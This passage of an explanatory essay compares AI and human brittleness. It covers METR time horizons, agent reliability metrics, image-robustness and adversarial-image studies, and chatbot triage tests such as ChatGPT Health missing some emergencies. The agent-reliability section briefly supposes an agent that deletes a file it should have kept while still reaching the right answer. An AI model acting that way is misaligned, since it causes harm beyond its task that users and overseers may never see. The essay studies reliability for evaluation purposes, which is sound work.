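The curve also cannot give a meaningful horizon for very reliable work. Extending the formula for Opus 4.5 to 99 per cent success gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but this figure depends too much on the choice of formula to mean much. METR estimates that measuring it properly would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The tasks would also need to be almost free of faults, because if 2 per cent of them were impossible, a perfect model would score 98 per cent and have no 99 per cent horizon.

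Newer models have made measurement harder. METR warns that any time horizon above 16 hours is unreliable on the set of tasks it used until at least May 2026. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models did worse on tasks that needed judgement than on coding. Length is therefore only one of the things that make a task hard. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also cites METR's acknowledgement that very few of its earlier tasks were punishing. The rest gave a model chances to recover from mistakes, which real work may not.

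### Reliability scores for agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) proposed twelve measures of agent reliability, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general research tasks and simulated customer service.

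Their measure of outcome consistency addresses the question that METR's curve leaves open. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at one task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others scores 1, while one that solves every task on half its attempts scores 0, though both have an average success rate of 50 per cent. GPT-5's results in METR's example would score about 0.67 if it succeeded half the time on each task in the mixed third. A high score may mean that the agent fails the same tasks every time, in which case trying again won't help.

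Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing accuracy under stress by normal accuracy and capping the result at 1. They made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent, changed the format of data, and reworded instructions. Most models scored close to the maximum on tool failures and format changes, but many still handled reworded instructions poorly. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination did not improve on the general research tasks. Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more.

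Rabanser and colleagues introduce robustness by asking whether a system degrades gracefully or fails abruptly, but their ratio can't distinguish the two because it compares normal conditions with a single level of stress, which gives only two points on a degradation curve. At level 3, A would score 92 ÷ 95 = 0.97 and B would score 74 ÷ 85 = 0.87, so A, the brittle system, would look more robust. At level 4, A would score 0.53 and B would score 0.82. Running the same test with tool failures at 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent would show whether performance drops abruptly.

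One safety score for agents is 1 minus the product of the probability of breaking a rule and the average severity of the violations. It is left out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. The safety score can also hide one, because an agent that commits a violation of the highest severity (1.0) in 1 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation (0.25) in 4 per cent.

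*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures by agents are benign but some are catastrophic. For agents that act on the outside world or retain memory, it adds two dimensions, recoverability and governability. It also recommends examining everything an agent does during a task, not only the final result, because an agent can reach the right answer after deleting a file it should have kept.

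Detecting rare failures takes far more runs than most benchmarks provide. The customer-service test has 26 verified tasks, and five attempts at each make 130 runs. If an agent failed catastrophically once in every 1,000 runs, there would be about an 88 per cent chance of seeing no such failure in all 130.

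## People and machines tested on the same degraded material

People degrade more gracefully than machines in some respects but not all. When people and image-recognition networks classified the same damaged pictures, people did far better in 2017, but by 2025 the best models matched or beat the best human participants. People and models still tend to fail on different pictures. People also seem much less affected by deliberately chosen changes to a picture, though researchers designed most of those changes to fool networks. These experiments all used pictures, so they don't settle the question for speech, written notes or reasoning.

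### Noise, contrast and blur

*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) describes a test, designed at the University of Tübingen, that people and networks could take on similar terms. Participants saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or bottle. The researchers kept the display short because the networks processed each image in a single pass, whereas a person with more time can go back over what they have seen. Random guessing would be right 6.25 per cent of the time.

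In the noise experiment, five students and three networks classified grey, low-contrast photographs. The researchers shifted the brightness of every pixel by a random amount up to a fixed limit, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The last two columns of the table give the limits at which accuracy fell to about 46 and 17 per cent.

| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise up to 0.1 | Noise limit for about 46% | Noise limit for about 17% |
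|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 0.06 | 0.10 |

With noise of up to 0.1, people lost 5 points and the networks lost between 46 and 51. VGG-16 started 9 points ahead of the people and finished 31 points behind.

Whether this makes the networks more brittle depends on the scale used to measure stress. People tolerated 3.5 to 6 times as much noise as the networks before their accuracy fell to about 46 per cent. Reducing accuracy from there to 17 per cent meant multiplying the noise by 1.7 for people and by 1.7 to 1.9 for the networks. So if each step on the scale multiplies the noise by the same factor, all four curves are about equally steep over that range, and the human curve starts falling at a higher noise level. The comparison is rough, because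 it uses two points per curve and the researchers matched accuracies only to within five percentage points. But it suggests that people tolerated more noise than the networks and did not fail more gradually.

People's advantage over the networks also varied with the kind of damage. Removing colour lowered the networks' accuracy by 4.8 points on average and people's by 1.9. At very low contrast, VGG-16 did at least as well as people, and it still got 17.5 per cent right when people were guessing. At a medium strength of a digital distortion that scrambles shapes and edges, people got 75.3 per cent right and the networks averaged 38.3 per cent.

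*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) extended the test to twelve distortions and 82,880 trials. People and networks did about equally well when the colours were changed. People did slightly better than networks on low-contrast pictures, and their advantage was larger on noisy, blurred and rotated ones.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by training networks on distorted pictures. A network trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion by a wide margin, so the networks' design didn't prevent them from coping with noise. But the improvement didn't transfer to other distortions, even similar ones. To a person, noise that shifts every pixel's brightness by a random amount looks much like salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, but a network trained on either one performed close to chance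 on the other. Even networks trained on eight kinds of picture at once got only 11 to 14 per cent right on the noise left out of their training, while a network trained on that noise got over 70 per cent.

People may have an unfair advantage in these tests, since they grow up seeing fog, rain and snow. Geirhos and colleagues replied that nobody grows up seeing most of their artificial distortions, and people coped with those too. They also noted that the number of possible distortions is unlimited, so a developer can't train a network on all of them. Their comparison on salt-and-pepper noise is informal, because they collected no proper human data for it.

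### More training data narrows the gap

Three years later, in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures. By then, the best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets. Noisy Student, a model trained on 300 million images, averaged 82.9 per cent, much higher than people did. People still did better on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

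Most of the improvement came from larger training sets. ResNet-50 averaged 55.9 per cent after training on about a million images, and a network of the same design averaged 67.7 per cent after training on 940 million.

Training networks to resist adversarial examples did not have the same benefit. Networks trained more strongly in this way tended to do worse on randomly damaged pictures, and turning the pictures by 90 degrees halved accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich's flip-rate test of one such defence gave the opposite result, so the effect may depend on the method and the measure. A network's resistance to attack therefore does not reliably predict how well it will work in bad weather or with a faulty camera.

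The 2021 averages left out any condition in which people scored below 20 per cent, so they don't cover the most severe damage. A more basic doubt is that a model trained on several hundred million web images might do well because many of those images were probably noisy, blurred or faded. The specialised networks in 2018 also did well on the kinds of damage included in their training.

### Distortions that were new to the models

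Li, Klein and colleagues tested this explanation in *LAION-C* (2025) with six distortions that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures with matching colours. Three others break the picture into bent vertical lines, add digital glitches, or lighten and darken alternate squares in a checkerboard pattern. The last two cover it with geometric shapes or with small "stickers" cut from other photographs.

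Nineteen students classified these pictures in 11,400 trials, with 2.5 seconds to look at each and a cash bonus for doing well. The table gives the percentage correct, averaged over five levels of severity. EVA-G had the best overall score of the models.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 28.0 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 18.8 |
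| Glitches | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 20.8 |
| Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 23.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 7.0 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 19.9 |

EVA-G beat the best person by 12 points overall, but its whole lead came from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. On the other three distortions (mosaics, vertical lines and glitches), the best person averaged 64.0 per cent and EVA-G 57.7. However, a related model, EVA02-L, came within half a point of the best person on glitches and was 3 points ahead on vertical lines. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1 and 50.2 per cent overall, above the average person but below the best.

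The stickers and shapes hid between 62 and 93 per cent of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that the models did well on these distortions by relying on the parts of the background that were still visible, much as a model can learn to recognise cows by the grass around them.

Li and colleagues also checked how much information the distortions had destroyed by training ViT-H, a large model, on pictures with the new distortions. Its score rose from 51.2 to 93.6 per cent on vertical lines and from 45.2 to 80.6 per cent on mosaics. The distorted pictures therefore still contained much of the information needed to classify them, and both people and models had lost more accuracy than the missing information could explain.

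The scores of ViT-H before this extra training also give a real example of two differently shaped degradation curves in one model.

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical lines | 79.9% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 36.1% | 19.4% |
| Checkerboard | 99.7% | 98.4% | 95.1% | 90.7% | 56.6% |

On vertical lines, ViT-H lost 10 to 19 points of accuracy at every step. On the checkerboard, it lost 9 points over the first three steps and then 34 in the last one, much like the brittle system A. Part of this drop comes from the uneven spacing of the levels. On a scale from 0 to 255, the typical change in brightness grew by 25 to 38 units at each earlier step and by about 65 at the last. But per unit of brightness, the model still lost accuracy about three times as fast in the last step as in the one before.

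People no longer cope better than the best image models when the damage to an image was not chosen to cause errors. They still cope better than smaller and older models such as ResNet-50, which scored less than half as much as the average person.

### Failing on different pictures

Two decision-makers with the same accuracy can make very different errors. In the 2017 experiment, people continued to use all 16 categories as the noise increased. With noise of up to 0.35, whatever the pictures showed, AlexNet classified 92 per cent of them as bottles and GoogLeNet 86 per cent, while VGG-16 classified 62.5 per cent as dogs. A supervisor would notice the problem at once in a batch of these answers, but could not detect it from a single answer of "bottle".

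*Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a measure called error consistency, which shows whether two decision-makers fail on the same pictures more often than chance would predict. It is

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Agreement here is the share of pictures that a person and a machine both get right or both get wrong. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

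Suppose a person and a model each classify the same 100 pictures and each get 80 right. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

| Pictures that both get wrong | Observed agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 1 |
| 8 | 76% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |

The correction for chance matters because accurate decision-makers always agree a lot. Two that are each right 95 per cent of the time must agree on at least 90 per cent of the pictures, even if they never make the same mistake.

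The networks tested in *Beyond accuracy* made very similar errors, but their error consistency with people was barely above chance. In the 2021 tests, CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with captions, had the highest consistency with people, at 0.28. Noisy Student scored 0.17, about the same as AlexNet, although it was almost twice as accurate. For comparison, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two networks of different design, had an error consistency of 0.74 with each other on sketches.

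The more accurate models also made more human-like errors on the five sets of pictures where people were still ahead, but not on the other twelve. LAION-C gave a similar result, with consistency between people and models ranging from 0 to 0.4. Some of the models' errors there would seem bizarre to a person. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro classified a mildly glitched picture of a dog as a bird, and its explanation described orange feathers in the picture.

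The difference between people's and models' errors has therefore largely persisted, unlike the gap in accuracy. This difference can be useful when one decision-maker checks another. If two networks with 80 per cent accuracy had an error consistency of 0.74, they would share about 16 of the 20 errors each made per 100 decisions, so the second would catch few of the first one's mistakes. A person and a model with the same accuracy but a consistency of 0.28 would share only 8 or 9. The errors they did not share would show up as disagreements, though someone would still have to work out which one was right.

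### What makes a comparison fair

Factors other than ability can lower a test score. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applied a distinction from cognitive science between competence, what a system knows or can do, and performance, what it does in a particular test. In the 2017 experiment, people failed to click on any category in 1.2 per cent of trials, and the researchers counted these as errors. Some of those people may have recognised the object but responded too slowly. A network never misses the deadline, but other factors can lower its score too. If it has learned 1,000 narrow labels, for example, its score on 16 broad categories depends partly on how the researchers combine the labels.

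The limit of 200 milliseconds handicaps people more than models, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more time. This makes the human lead in 2018 more convincing and the models' lead in 2021 less so. Limited time is a less plausible explanation for people's results on LAION-C, where they had more than ten times as long to look.

Critics can also judge machines too harshly by comparing them with an inflated idea of human competence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation", a term that Buckner introduced in 2013 for measuring nonhuman performance this way. GPT-4o, for example, got 46 per cent of the LAION-C pictures wrong, while the average person got 53 per cent wrong. Someone who saw only GPT-4o's error rate might call it brittle.

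The choice of test material can matter even more. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment by Ullman, Assif, Fetaya and Harari, who repeatedly cropped or blurred a picture until most people could no longer recognise the object. They measured the "recognition gap", the drop in the share of correct answers between the last picture most people recognised and the slightly smaller or blurrier one they didn't. If 90 per cent recognised the first and 20 per cent the second, the gap would be 0.7.

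The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the vision algorithms, so people were more brittle on these pictures. But the researchers had chosen the pictures by searching for the point at which people failed. When other researchers let a machine choose the crops, a network had a fairly large gap and people had a small one. A small gap isn't always a good sign, since a model that recognised neither picture would have a gap of zero.

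### Adversarial images shown to people

Adversarial examples are also found by a search, which almost always targets a network. An attacker can calculate how each pixel affects a network's answer, but nobody can do this for a brain. Researchers therefore have no established way to compare how well people and networks resist such attacks, as Geirhos and colleagues pointed out in their 2017 paper. Researchers can still show people pictures that were designed to fool networks.

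In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) looked for changes to pictures that would fool many different networks, because they expected these to be the most likely to affect people too. They also adjusted the networks to imitate the first stages of human vision. When people had only a short time to look, the changes influenced how they classified the pictures.

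In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that much subtler changes influenced perception. Participants had to choose, for example, which of two altered versions of a picture looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed something else.

A forced choice can detect a very weak influence. Suppose people choose the version of a picture altered towards "cat" in 550 of 1,000 trials. Chance alone would give about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the alteration almost certainly influenced their choices. But it changed the answer in only about one trial in twenty, and people can choose the altered picture of a vase without believing that it shows a cat. A network, by contrast, may confidently classify an altered picture of an elephant as a clock.

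These outcomes are too different for their effect sizes to be compared directly, but other figures give a rough idea of the difference. Goodfellow and colleagues' undefended network got about nine in ten altered digits wrong, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues expected people to get about nine in ten attacked photographs right. The difference is very large, although an exact ratio can't be calculated because the pictures and attacks were not the same.

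Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how a network would classify adversarial images. In some of these images, changing only 2 per cent of the pixels, near the border, was enough to make a network mistake the pictured object for another, such as a daisy for a jaguar. They concluded that human intuition predicts machine errors better than researchers had assumed.

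*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much this shows. Its re-analysis of the original data found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly between pictures. People seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. In new experiments that controlled for the choice of pictures and answers, agreement fell almost to chance. However, eLife's reviewers noted, in comments published with the paper, that the re-analysis still showed agreement significantly above chance. Correctly guessing a network's answer is also weak evidence that a person sees the picture in the same way, since someone can recognise a daisy and still guess that the network will get it wrong.

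People have a clear advantage over networks against attacks designed for networks, much larger than any they still have with random noise. But the cropped pictures suggest that people might not resist an equally thorough search for their own weaknesses, because a search using only cropping and blurring found small changes that made most people fail.

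## Brittleness in clinical triage

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care. Triage levels form a scale, unlike labels such as "dog" and "bird", so an answer can be slightly or badly wrong. Underestimating a patient's urgency also tends to do more harm than overestimating it by the same amount.

Many emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels. Patients at level 1 need life-saving treatment immediately, and patients at level 2 should not wait. Nurses divide everyone else among levels 3, 4 and 5, mainly by how many resources, such as blood tests and scans, they expect each patient to need. Researchers who test chatbots have used four levels of advice for someone at home: A (monitor the problem at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) and D (go to the emergency department now).

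### The cost of each kind of error

Under-triage means rating a patient's case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent. According to *Triage Knowledge and Practice and Associated Factors*, under-triage overlooks patients who are rapidly getting worse, while over-triage wastes staff time and equipment. Over-triage is common even when injuries look serious. *Pediatric triage variations among nurses, pediatric and emergency residents* cites a study of injured children in which 61 per cent of those with apparently severe trauma went home within 24 hours.

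Suppose missing an emergency does R times as much harm as sending someone to the emergency department needlessly, and p is the chance that a particular patient has an emergency. Sending the patient does less harm on average when

p × R > 1 − p, or p > 1 ÷ (R + 1).

If R is 20, the cut-off is 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. It still makes sense to send patients at that cut-off, even though 20 in 21 of them will not have an emergency. A high rate of over-triage is therefore not, by itself, a sign of poor judgement.

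R can also change during a shift. When the department is full, each patient flagged unnecessarily delays someone who is ill, so R might drop to 5 and the cut-off would rise to 1 in 6, or about 17 per cent. A nurse may therefore have a good reason to flag fewer patients on a busy night.

### How often nurses choose the wrong level

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 US hospitals between 2016 and 2020. It estimated that staff chose the wrong triage level in about a third of visits. Most of these errors were over-triage. Staff under-triaged about 3 per cent of all visits but recognised only 66 per cent of critically ill patients.

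These figures are compatible because critical illness is rare. If 10 of every 1,000 patients are critically ill and staff miss 3 or 4 of them, those misses add less than half a percentage point to the overall error rate. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would hardly notice them.

The error rate also depends heavily on how researchers decide which triage level was correct. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* compared the Emergency Severity Index with a new scale in 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness. The standard for both scales was whether the patient later went to a critical care unit.

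| Scale | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Severity Index | 1.3% | 65.5% |
| New scale | 4.1% | 25.5% |

By this standard, the index was wrong for two patients in three, twice the rate that Sax and colleagues found. But the standard relies on hindsight. A patient with chest pain counts as over-triaged if tests later rule out a heart attack, even though the nurse could not have known that at triage.

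The new scale reduced over-triage by 40 points and raised under-triage by 2.8 points. If those figures are accurate, it does less harm overall as long as under-triaging a patient is less than about 14 times as harmful as over-triaging one. With so few patients, however, the difference in under-triage could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

Written scenarios avoid the problem of hindsight because experts set the correct triage level in advance, but staff also did poorly on these. In *Pediatric triage variations*, nurses chose the wrong level for 51.3 per cent of standard scenarios about children, trainee doctors in emergency medicine for 56.6 per cent, and trainee doctors in paediatrics for 59.9 per cent. Human error rates range from a third to two-thirds, so there is no single human baseline for judging a chatbot.

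### What crowding does to triage

The little evidence available suggests that the stress of an overcrowded department doesn't make triage less accurate. *Triage accuracy and causes of mistriage*, which used records from Korean emergency departments, found no association between accuracy and the number of patients arriving per hour. It also describes earlier research in which crowding lengthened the wait for triage but did not affect where nurses sent patients.

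If so, nurses protect their accuracy by letting the queue grow, much as a tired person can stay accurate by responding more slowly. Suppose one nurse takes 2.4 minutes per patient, about the average in the comparison of the two scales, so she can assess 25 patients an hour. Nobody waits if 20 patients arrive each hour at even intervals, but if 30 arrive, the queue grows by 5 every hour. After three hours, 15 people are waiting, and the next arrival will wait 36 minutes for triage.

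The nurse is as accurate as before, but a patient with a heart attack has waited more than half an hour. In this example, patients do not wait when there are up to 25 arrivals an hour. Above that rate, the wait keeps growing for as long as the rush lasts. A department's waiting times can therefore be brittle even if its accuracy stays constant as arrivals increase.

The evidence on accuracy is weak, though. The Korean study took its records from randomly chosen dates, which would include few of the worst nights. Other researchers have studied samples that could not reveal under-triage. For example, O'Connor, Gatien and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating the effect of emergency department crowding on triage destination*, reviewed 500 patients whom staff had rated as high acuity and later sent home, so their sample left out everyone whom a nurse had wrongly rated as low acuity.

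### ChatGPT Health and two emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for questions about the user's own health, on 7 January 2026. Within four days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had collected 960 responses from it for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results. They presented each of the 60 vignettes in 16 conditions by varying four details: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. Three physicians set the correct triage levels from clinical guidelines and agreed closely. Half the vignettes had one correct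 level, and the other half were borderline, with two acceptable levels.

The table shows the results for the vignettes with one correct level.

| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
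| D: emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The 52 per cent figure for emergencies, which attracted the most attention, comes from only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood).

| Emergencies under-triaged | With measurements | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

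Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four more: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the rate of under-triage from 52 to 17 per cent. Both percentages depend on which conditions the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often the product misses emergencies in general.

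ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies with unmistakable signs but often missed those in which the danger came from how the illness was likely to progress. In the asthma vignette with measurements, the patient had wheezed for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and had a raised level of carbon dioxide in the blood, a sign of approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health sometimes pointed out this sign but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A doctor who fixates on a first diagnosis explains away contrary findings in a similar way, although ChatGPT Health received all the findings in a single message.

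Leaving out the measurements lowered ChatGPT Health's accuracy on the clear cases from 77.9 to 54.6 per cent. Much of this loss came from over-triage, the safer kind of error, which rose from 34.4 to 95.3 per cent among patients who could have stayed at home. The measurements made no reliable difference for the emergencies.

The chatbot's stated confidence was almost no help in finding the errors. It averaged 79.3 per cent for correct answers and 76.1 per cent for wrong ones, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found no reliable relation between confidence and accuracy within the same vignette. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports a similar problem. Of 1,665 confidence ratings, 95.6 per cent were "high", including those for all 23 under-triaged emergencies. This result is consistent with confidence being unrelated to accuracy, in which case all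 23 would be "high" about 36 per cent of the time.

ChatGPT Health's brittleness was clearest in its banner directing people to a suicide crisis line. In one vignette about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 conditions when the message gave only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal test results. Normal results don't make a person with suicidal thoughts safe, so they should not have affected the banner.

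The researchers then tested seven such scenarios, each with and without test results, making 14 vignettes. In one scenario the effect was reversed, and the banner appeared in all 16 responses with results and 7 of 16 without. Ten of the 14 vignettes never produced the banner. Test results therefore don't suppress the banner in general, and the researchers found no consistent relation between its appearance and the severity of the case.

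### When a relative plays down the symptoms

Ramaswamy and colleagues also reported an odds ratio of 11.7 for the effect of a friend or relative minimising the symptoms, but their supplement shows that this figure covers only the 30 borderline vignettes. The recommendation shifted from its baseline level in 8 of 240 responses (3.3 per cent) without such a remark and in 32 of 240 (13.3 per cent) with one.

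The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In these totals, the odds of a shift rose from 8 ÷ 232 to 32 ÷ 208, a ratio of about 4.5. The published 11.7 is higher because it comes from a statistical model that compares responses to the same vignette. For example, if a remark raises the rate of shifts from 50 to 90 per cent in one vignette and from 1 to 8.3 per cent in another, the odds ratio is about 9 in each. Pooling the two gives a rise from 25.5 to 49 per cent and an odds ratio of only 2.8. Both calculations are legitimate, but the plain rates, which show four times as many shifts, are easier to understand.

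These shifts were also less dangerous than the ratio suggests. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, and only 3 of the 480 responses to borderline vignettes were below the lowest acceptable level. Among clear cases that needed care within 48 hours, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 15 of 112 with the relative's remark and 20 of 112 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. This test therefore provides no evidence that the remark made the advice less safe, although it did make the advice less stable on borderline cases.

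### One letter or a full answer

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design did not reflect how conversations with ChatGPT Health usually unfold. According to Digital Health Insights, the company also argued that the product is meant for conversations in which users add information in reply to follow-up questions. The test prompt required it to choose one of four letters, to rely only on the message, and to choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

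Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered. They wrote their own version of the asthma case and gave it to five models 25 times in each format. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

| Model | One letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
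| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three models went from failing on most or all attempts to succeeding every time, although the patient's condition was the same. In the first version of their paper, from March 2026, the researchers concluded that the evaluation's format, not the models' capability, caused the failures.

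They later narrowed that claim and added a test of six models on one version of each of Ramaswamy and colleagues' 60 vignettes. They also had a language model rewrite each vignette as a message a patient might send. The last column of the table covers the four original emergency vignettes.

| Format | Acceptable answers, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter | 81.8% | 17% |
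| Patient's message, free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's message, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |

This time free text tripled the rate of missed emergencies, although overall accuracy varied by less than 6 points between the formats.

All the free-text answers scored as under-triage recommended getting care the same day. The scale has no level for this, because C allows up to 48 hours and D means immediately. Two language models acting as judges scored these answers as C. If they had scored them as D, the under-triage rate for free-text answers would have been zero.

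Scoring alone doesn't explain the misses, though. A person with ketoacidosis who books an afternoon appointment with a family doctor loses several hours and arrives somewhere that can't treat the condition. But 60 per cent of the free-text answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient was asked to check or report. The test ended before the patient could answer, so nobody knows what these models would have recommended next.

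Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was not available in their region. Their results for emergencies rest on four vignettes, and the free-text scores depend on two judges, who disagreed on 11.5 per cent of answers to the patient-style messages. A physician who checked a deliberately difficult sample agreed with both judges on only 4 of 23 answers. When the researchers asked again about the 15 most disputed answers, the physician agreed with at least one judge each time about what the model had recommended. But the level of care the physician considered right was within the benchmark's accepted range for only 6 of the 15, so much of the dispute was about which care was correct.

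They point out that ChatGPT Health missed only one emergency in four when it received the same versions of the vignettes as their six models, far below the published 52 per cent. This comparison makes ChatGPT Health look better than it should. The version they used describes a white man, with no remark from a relative and no obstacle to care. For the asthma vignette without measurements, this version was the only one of 16 that led ChatGPT Health to recommend emergency care. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran each version once, so the exception could be due to the wording or to chance.

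In the appendix to their paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues also report giving Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 versions of the ketoacidosis vignette without measurements. It recommended emergency care in all 8 versions with no minimising remark from a relative, but in only 1 of the 8 with one. On the matching asthma vignette, it did so in 5 of 8 versions without the remark and 2 of 8 with it. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 cases. A relative's remark can therefore cause dangerous under-triage even in a clear emergency, but the effect varies greatly between models.

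### A flawed test or a brittle model?

Asking a model to answer with a single letter doesn't change how urgently a patient needs care, so it is a perturbation, like a misspelt word. A model that recommends emergency care in every free-text answer but never when it has to choose a letter is brittle by definition. A test that requires a letter is also flawed if it is meant to predict what happens to people who chat with the product at home, because they don't ask for one.

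For other uses, the forced choice is realistic. Hospital software that ranks a queue has to assign each patient a level, and a nurse with forty people waiting can't read a paragraph of conditional advice about each one. If a developer takes a model that does well in conversation and makes it return a level, its advice could become unreliable even though the model hasn't changed.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate changes in what a model recommends from changes in how the recommendation is scored, because each format produces a new response. A study could separate them by having a model write its advice freely, then having both the model and several clinicians assign a lettered urgency level to that text. If the model chose a less urgent level than the clinicians did, the fault would lie in how it converted the advice to a letter.

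Some evidence for a fault of this kind comes from the internal activity of smaller models. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a case might need emergency care. When it used activity from the patient description in the prompt, the classifier ranked a random emergency above a random other case at least 95 per cent of the time, whichever answer format followed. It did less well with activity from the point just before the model chose a letter, where the internal features that the researchers had identified as medical were inactive.

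These models seem to have encoded the urgency of a case equally well in both formats but used it less when choosing a letter. The evidence is only suggestive, because a classifier can extract information that the model never uses. The effect of format on accuracy also varied between models. Free text raised accuracy by 17 points over a single letter in a version of Google's Gemma 3 with four billion weights, but lowered it by 10 points in a version with 12 billion. Requiring a letter therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, and a developer would have to test each model in the format it will use.

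Ramaswamy and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to this criticism, but they answered a similar one before publication. A reviewer suggested letting ChatGPT Health respond freely and then assigning its answers to levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that single-letter answers made the results reproducible and left less room for subjective interpretation. They accepted that the format might miss the hedged advice of an ordinary conversation, and confirmed that they had tried no other wording. The judges' disagreements in the later study suggest that the worry about subjective interpretation was reasonable.

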